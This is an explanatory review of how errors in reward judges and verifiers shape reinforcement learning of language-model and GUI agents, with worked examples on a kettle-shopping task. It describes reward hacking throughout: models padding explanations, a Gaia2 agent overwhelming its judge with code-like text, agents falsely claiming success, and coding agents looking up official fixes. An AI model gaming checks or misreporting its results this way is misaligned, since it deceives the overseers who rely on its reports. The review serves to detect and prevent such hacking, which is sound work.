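*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a text task in which a program could check even the model's reasons. A set of rules allowed or blocked requests according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. The features had only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program could work out exactly which features mattered.

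The researchers trained the model against several deliberately flawed verifiers, while the exact program scored every run without affecting the reward. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, the model cited eight features when three were enough.

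On 96 test cases from rules the model had not trained on, the flawed verifier gave the model a final score of 0.940, although its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A model trained with the exact reward instead improved to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The researchers repeated the comparison ten times in different software, varying the model and the training method. Training with the flawed verifier always produced a lower true score than exact training did, and in seven cases the difference was more than two standard errors. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments, and the researchers tried but failed to explain the discrepancy.

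#### Behaviour that changes with the reward

Counting the cited features revealed the padding. In the two original runs with this verifier, the average count rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. Within the first third of training, the counts had diverged from those in most of the other experiments. The explanations did not get longer, so a developer who tracked only their length would have missed the change.

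A GUI developer could track the agent's habits in the same way, for example by counting how often it skips sorting the results. People can use a change in this count to choose which runs to read, though the change does not prove hacking.

As UI-TARS-2's reward on the general website tasks rose, the agent took fewer steps to finish. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* plausibly attributes this to the agent learning the tasks and needing less exploration. But an agent that had learned to skip checks and stop early would also take fewer steps and earn more reward. Reading short accepted runs from late in training would have been a good way to decide between these explanations.

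Researchers can also plant a loophole and have a program record whenever an agent uses it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, 2026) did this in text games, for example by hiding the solution in a file the agent could open. They tested existing models and did not train any. Models generally exploited the loopholes more often as the games became harder. In a series of Wordle games, a model that had exploited a loophole once almost always did so again. A developer with little time to read runs might therefore start with the hardest tasks. Planted loopholes belong in separate tests, because rewarding their use during training could teach the agent to look for more.

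### Testing a judge before training

Before training starts, a developer can test the judge on versions of a run whose true outcomes are known. For the kettle task, these could include a correct run, one that stops before pressing the basket button, and one that buys a more expensive kettle and claims it was the cheapest. Producing the failures by using the shop is safer than editing screenshots, because a judge might reject an edited image for the wrong reason.

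Arunkumar and colleagues tested each verifier on faithful, incomplete, padded and wrong explanations. They measured its selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. For an ORM that gives only 0 or 1, comparing a success with a failure gives

selection error = (FPR + FNR) / 2,

which is simply one minus balanced accuracy. The judge in the example above, with an FPR of 29% and an FNR of 7%, has a selection error of 18%.

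Selection error alone is not enough to identify the verifiers that a policy will exploit. A verifier with heavy random noise had a selection error of 31%, but the model trained against it did not learn to pad. The padding-blind verifier had a lower error, 21%, but was more dangerous because it consistently overrated padded explanations, which the model could easily produce. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average.

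A language model also served as one of the verifiers. It scored explanations too generously at the start of training, but it preferred the worse of two explanations in only 9% of comparisons on the training rules, and training against it did no measurable harm. This is encouraging evidence for using learned judges, though it comes from one training run on a narrow task.

Error rates should be measured separately for each kind of failure. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested programs that check maths answers, tool calls and code by generating several kinds of wrong answer. One widely available maths checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers under Ray's strict definition, an FPR of 17%. All ten were the same kind of incomplete answer, which the checker accepted every time. Training against this checker would reward a policy whenever it gave that kind of answer, so the 17%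 average is a poor guide to what the policy would learn.

Ray also kept the wrong answers that a flawed verifier accepted, altered them and tested them again. After one round, every remaining candidate was a wrong answer that the verifier accepted. In a simple simulated search for high-scoring maths answers, a flawed verifier gave an average reward of 0.97 when only 15% of the answers were correct. These figures show how quickly a search can find a weakness, but they don't measure how weak real judges are, because Ray built most of the flaws deliberately and did not train a language model.

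The same approach could help with a GUI judge. If the judge accepts a failed shopping run that ends with a confident statement, the developer can try other wording, then try similar statements on email and spreadsheet tasks, to see how widely the exploit works.

How much such tests catch depends on whether training creates new kinds of errors or only multiplies existing ones. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the mix of errors hardly changed during training. Of the 53,447 criteria that the judge wrongly credited, about a third were only partly met, and about another third were inferred by the judge though the response never stated them. For most of the rest, the response addressed the topic without making the required point. The model mainly learned to cause more of the errors the judge already made, and tests before training could have revealed those errors.

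The agent in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) found a less predictable way to exploit its judge. Gaia2 is a benchmark of tasks in a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other applications, which agents operate by calling tools instead of looking at a screen. Its verifier compares each action that changes something with a reference action. When the action contains free text, such as a message to the user, a language model decides whether the text matches the reference.

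Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. On search tasks, the only such action a successful agent needs to take is sending its answer to the user. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code-like text that contained no answer. This text overwhelmed the language model judge, which accepted it despite having the correct answer. A reference answer would therefore not have made UI-TARS-2's browsing reward safe either.

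They added a task-independent check on the style of the message, which stopped the exploit in later experiments. They do not report how often the agent had used the exploit. The repaired verifier may be the one that reached 99% precision on 450 hand-labelled runs. Those runs came from various existing models, so this score does not show whether the trained agent could fool the verifier.

Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier on altered reference actions, where some changes should make the action wrong and others should not, and checked that it judged them correctly. They warn that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and may not resemble what a real agent does. Once a developer finds a new exploit, adding it to the tests prevents it from returning unnoticed. The agent can still find another, so the developer has to label new runs after each repair.

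## What do a judge's errors do to training?

A judge's errors slow training if they are random, but misdirect it if they favour a kind of failed run that the agent can learn to produce. Two judges with the same recall and the same false positive rate (FPR) can therefore have very different effects on training. ByteDance's explanation of why its imperfect ORM worked leaves out this difference.

### The partial-credit argument

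The ORM for UI-TARS-2 often accepted failed runs, but the agent still improved. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* attributes this to the correct steps in those runs, arguing that the benefit of reinforcing them outweighs the harm of reinforcing the wrong steps. It reports no experiment that tests this explanation.

The argument sounds reasonable for the kettle task. An agent that searches for blue kettles, opens the first one, puts it in the basket and stops has done everything a successful agent does except compare prices.

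Training compares runs with each other, so the number of correct steps in a run matters less than it seems. If every run begins with a click on the search box, training encourages that click in the accepted runs and discourages it just as much in the rejected ones. For partial credit to help, the failed runs that the judge accepts must contain useful steps that many rejected runs lack, and their wrong steps must not be the reason the judge accepted them.

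### One update with 16 runs

Suppose the agent attempts the kettle task 16 times and succeeds in 4. The judge has a recall of 93% and an FPR of 29%, so on average it accepts 3.7 of the successes and 3.5 of the 12 failures. Almost half of the rewards go to failures. The mean reward is 7.2 / 16, or 0.45.

| | Runs | Average reward | Difference from the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 4 | 0.93 | +0.48 |
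| Failures | 12 | 0.29 | −0.16 |

On average, training still pushes the agent in the right direction. Each accepted failure gets a reward 0.55 above the mean, but the judge also rejects an average of 8.5 failures, each 0.45 below the mean, and these outweigh the accepted ones. So a judge with many false positives can train an agent even without partial credit.

Now suppose that in 3 of the 12 failures the agent took the first blue kettle and wrote that it was the cheapest, and that the judge always accepts such runs. The overall FPR is still 29% if the judge accepts only about 5% of the other 9 failures.

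| | Runs | Average reward | Difference from the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 4 | 0.93 | +0.48 |
| First kettle, claimed to be the cheapest | 3 | 1.00 | +0.55 |
| Other failures | 9 | 0.05 | −0.40 |

The judge's recall and FPR are the same as before, and the average failure is still 0.16 below the mean. But training now reinforces the habit slightly more than it reinforces success.

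The damage from a judge's errors takes a while to appear. In a simple model of selection, each kind of run's share changes at a rate equal to that share times its reward minus the mean reward, where the subtraction is done first. The units of time are arbitrary.

| | Start | Time 4 | Time 20 | Time 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 25% | 49% | 25% | 4% |
| First kettle, claimed to be the cheapest | 19% | 48% | 75% | 96% |
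| Mean reward | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

At first, successes and the habit both become more common as the other failures become rarer. Once those other failures are nearly gone, the habit slowly replaces the successes. A developer who stopped training at time 4 would have an agent that succeeds twice as often as before, and could reasonably conclude that the judge's errors had done no harm.

In this model, the habit displaces successes only because the judge rejects 7% of them. If the judge accepted every success, both would earn the same reward and neither would displace the other. The agent might also find a way of succeeding that the judge always accepts, such as opening the basket before stopping.

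More generally, training encourages a kind of run if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the agent's runs on average. In this example, that average starts at 45% and rises during training. A trick that fools the judge 60% of the time would spread until the average passed 60%, and then die out.

### Which steps get the credit?

For each step in the same update, the table gives the sum of the differences between reward and group mean over the runs that contain that step. With a perfect judge, the mean reward would be 0.25, so each success would be 0.75 above the mean and each failure 0.25 below it.

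| Step | Runs that contain it | Perfect judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking the search box | All 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening the page of a blue kettle | The successes, the 3.5 accepted failures and half of the rejected failures | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| Sorting by price | The successes only | +3.0 | +1.9 |
| Claiming without checking that the kettle is the cheapest | The accepted failures only | −0.9 | +1.9 |

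ByteDance's argument holds for the second row. The lenient judge reinforces opening a kettle's page more strongly than a perfect judge would, because it also rewards failed runs that reached the page. But it reinforces the false claim as strongly as the price sorting that the task depends on.

The second row also stops affecting training once nearly every run opens a kettle's page, because a step that all runs share gets no net reinforcement. Partial credit is therefore most useful to an agent that is still learning the basics. It does little for an agent that usually gets close, because the failures that the judge accepts are mainly like the successes apart from their mistakes.

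This calculation assumes that every step in a run gets the same credit, as in GRPO. ByteDance instead used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a second model, the value model, predicts the final reward from the run so far. A step gets more credit if the run then turns out better than predicted, so steps in the same run can get different amounts. However, the value model learns to predict the judge's verdict, so if a false closing statement makes the judge accept a run, the value model may learn to credit that statement.

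#### Tests with GUI agents

In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding progress in failed runs can help a GUI agent on Android tasks. A language model reads a successful run and lists its milestones, such as clicking the search button. If a failed run reaches three of four milestones, each of its steps earns 0.75, and the steps that reached a milestone earn a bonus. In successful runs, only the steps that reached a milestone earn extra reward. The weight of these extra rewards shrinks as training goes on.

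A 7-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 44.0% of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, compared with 39.7% for the same agent trained on outcomes alone and 32.8% before training. The gain over training on outcomes alone is five tasks, and it reflects the combined effect of the changes for failed and successful runs.

This supports ByteDance's premise that failed runs contain useful steps, but false positives assign credit differently. Zheng and colleagues reward every failed run according to how far it got. A lenient judge gives the full reward to the failures it marks as successes and nothing to the others, even if some of them got further.

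Telling good steps from bad ones also helps when the outcome reward is accurate. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on OSWorld tasks in Chrome and two LibreOffice programs, where scripts checked the outcome. Outcome rewards alone raised the agent's average success rate over three test runs from 22.6% to 30.4%, and adding a reward for each step raised it to 34.5%. To set the step rewards, a model splits each attempt at a task into subgoals and scores each action and each subgoal. A step's reward is the product of the two scores, so a correct click toward a useless subgoal earns little.

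To test ByteDance's claim directly, researchers could train three copies of one agent on tasks with scripted checks. The first would learn from the ORM's verdicts, and the second from the same verdicts with all the false positives removed. The third would get as many false rewards as the first, but on failed runs chosen at random. If partial credit explains ByteDance's result, the first copy should do better than the other two.

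### Random errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the run truly succeeded. Then

expected reward = FPR + (recall − FPR) × true outcome,

where the true outcome is 1 or 0. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant FPR, so what remains is the true signal multiplied by Youden's J. In the first 16-run example, J is 0.64, and the differences of +0.48 and −0.16 are exactly 64% of the +0.75 and −0.25 that a perfect judge would give. GRPO then divides by the spread of the rewards, which in this case lowers the figure to about 56%.

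*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) concludes that random noise changes how fast a model learns but not what it learns, as long as J is above zero. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns the wrong answers. Experiments with artificial noise on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero. Slower learning can still produce a worse agent, though, because a real training run has a limited budget.

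#### The 20% result

The most encouraging result comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B, a language model, to write short Python programs, and rewarded it for the share of unit tests each program passed. When they corrupted the rewards at rates of up to 20%, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached with clean rewards. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 30%, the average score was two points lower than with clean rewards.

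To create this noise, Plesner and colleagues gave each problem a 20% chance of having every test result inverted for all of the model's attempts. Inverting the whole group of attempts exactly reverses the update, so the four in five updates that are correct outweigh the one that is reversed. A GUI judge is unlikely to err this way, because it would have to accept every failure in a group and reject every success.

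Errors in individual attempts did more harm than errors in whole groups. Inverting the results of individual attempts at a rate of 10% lowered the model's best score by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 points for inverting whole groups at the same rate.

Part of the reason is how GRPO treats a group in which every run has failed. With correct rewards, all the runs score the same, so the group causes no update. If the judge accepts one of eight failed runs by mistake, that run's reward is 2.6 standard deviations above the group's mean, and training reinforces it strongly. Inverting every reward in the group would again cause no update, because all eight would still be equal.

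GUI agents often face tasks they cannot yet do. At an FPR of 29%, the chance that a judge accepts at least one of 16 failed runs is 1 − 0.71¹⁶, or 99.6%. Nearly every group on such a task therefore produces an update, and every run it rewards is a failure. These updates push in no consistent direction if the judge's errors are random, but if the judge favours confident false claims, the updates teach the agent to make them.

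Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with models that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass, a setup closer to an ORM. The trained model's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. It was 90.0% with the real tests and 48.7% before training. Training with the smaller judge was therefore clearly better than no training, but the score was almost 20 points lower than with the real tests. These figures come from one training run per judge, and the two judges differed in the number and kind of their errors.

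Some models tolerate much less noise than others. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were inverted, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% noise, although J was still 0.4.

### Repeatable errors

Youden's J is a poor guide to how training will go if the judge's errors follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed verifiers, and found that neither J nor the overall error rate reliably predicted whether a flaw would delay learning, cap it or ruin it. When a verifier wrongly rewarded a trigger, such as a particular word, the effect depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model already used it. The same two factors apply in the 16-run example, where the first-kettle habit spreads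 because the judge always accepts it and the agent already does it in 3 of the 16 runs.

The most striking evidence that patterns in a judge's errors matter is a 38-point gap in *Wrong the Same Way*. The model was a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters that learned to multiply single-digit numbers. In this test, the verifier accepted two wrong answers to each of the 64 problems, one shared by all the problems and one specific to that problem.

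The researchers then compared two repairs. One stopped the verifier from accepting the shared wrong answer, and the other stopped it from accepting any of the specific ones. Each removed 64 errors, so the two would score the same on a test of the verifier.

| Size of each update (learning rate) | Advantage of removing the shared error |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 ± 2 points of true accuracy |
| 0.003 | 38 ± 9 points of true accuracy |

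The training reward was at least 97.3% in every case, so the problem was not visible in it. By their own rule for choosing a learning rate, the researchers would have used the smaller one, so 8 points is the more representative figure.

What the network learns on one problem also changes its answers to others. If the verifier rejects one kind of wrong answer on most problems, training makes that kind of answer less likely on all problems, so it can disappear even from the few where the verifier accepts it.

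That mechanism may also explain why some leaky verifiers do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families to write programs, using weak tests that accepted some wrong programs. Training did not increase the share of accepted programs that were wrong. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the leaks raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2.

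*Wrong the Same Way* suggests that this is because each leak was specific to one task, so no single trick worked on many tasks. This is a hypothesis, since nobody has measured how widely the leaks were shared across tasks. The averages also did not show that close to half of the leaked reward still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified from the tests alone.

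### Which error costs more?

When errors are random, false positives and false negatives weaken the training signal equally before GRPO's rescaling, because J subtracts both error rates equally. The earlier example of 16 runs with 4 successes can also be used to compare the lenient judge with a strict one that has the same J.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 93% | 71% |
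| FPR | 29% | 7% |
| Successes rewarded | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Failures rewarded | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Average success, difference from the mean | +0.48 | +0.48 |
| The same after GRPO's rescaling | +0.96 | +1.14 |

The strict judge gives a stronger signal after rescaling because its rewards vary less. If 12 of the 16 runs had succeeded, the lenient judge would give the stronger signal, by the same factor. False positives should therefore weaken the signal more than false negatives when the agent usually fails, and less when it usually succeeds.

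This could partly explain why the experiments disagree. In experiments by Rad and colleagues with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. All these scores are low, so the model usually failed. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that found random false negatives more damaging than false positives on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that many language models solve easily.

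Errors that follow a pattern are harder to compare. A repeatable false positive can teach the agent to stop doing the task, while a repeatable false negative usually teaches it to do the task differently. Suppose one of the four successful kettle runs goes straight to the product's web address, and the judge always rejects that route. That run's reward is then about 0.4 below the group mean, more than twice as far below as the average failure's. The agent will abandon the shortcut, but it can still learn to use the search box.

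The harm is greater if the judge rejects the only route that works, or the only one the agent has found. Sampling more runs, as *CUARewardBench* suggests, can make up for random rejections, but not for a judge that always rejects a certain kind of success. False negatives may also be concentrated on the hardest tasks, where successes are rarest. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

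Very lenient judges also weaken the training signal, because the agent learns nothing from a group in which every run earns a 1. One verifier that Arunkumar and colleagues tested checked only the model's decision, not its reasons. The model soon got every decision right, so 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal. A GUI judge that accepts nearly everything would have the same effect, and once all the agent's runs shared a bad habit, there would be no signal to correct it.

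Arunkumar and colleagues also measured the damage per unit of selection error, which is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. Verifiers that scored explanations too high did 2.3 times as much damage per unit as those that scored them too low, but this comparison rests on only four verifiers. Overrating also did more damage in their replications, though the uncertainty was too large to confirm the size of the difference.

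Evidence from coding agents also suggests that exploitable false positives do substantial harm to training. Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, filtered out tasks with unreliable tests and monitored its agents for shortcuts such as looking up the official fix. Across three software engineering benchmarks, the share of tasks solved by such hacks fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved properly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If these two shares add up to the apparent success rate, that rate fell by almost eight points even though the agents properly solved more tasks.

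For GUI agents, the most direct comparison comes from Shang and colleagues, who trained their agent with step rewards from their own judge and, separately, from SeekJudge. On a separate benchmark of labelled steps, their judge found 57% of the wrong steps, compared with about a third for SeekJudge. Their judge also raised more false alarms, since only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong, compared with 44% for SeekJudge. The agent trained with their judge reached 34.5%, and the one trained with SeekJudge reached 31.4%. This fits the view that accepting wrong steps harms training more than rejecting good ones, but the two judges also calculate their scores differently, and scripts supplied the outcome reward in both cases.

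The OS-Themis experiments can't settle the question for whole runs, because the large version of OS-Themis made fewer errors of both kinds than the ZeroGUI judge it was compared with. A cleaner experiment would start from accurate script checks and add errors deliberately. One agent would train with extra false positives and another with extra false negatives, at the same J. Each condition would need two versions, one with random errors and one in which the judge always misjudges the same kind of run.
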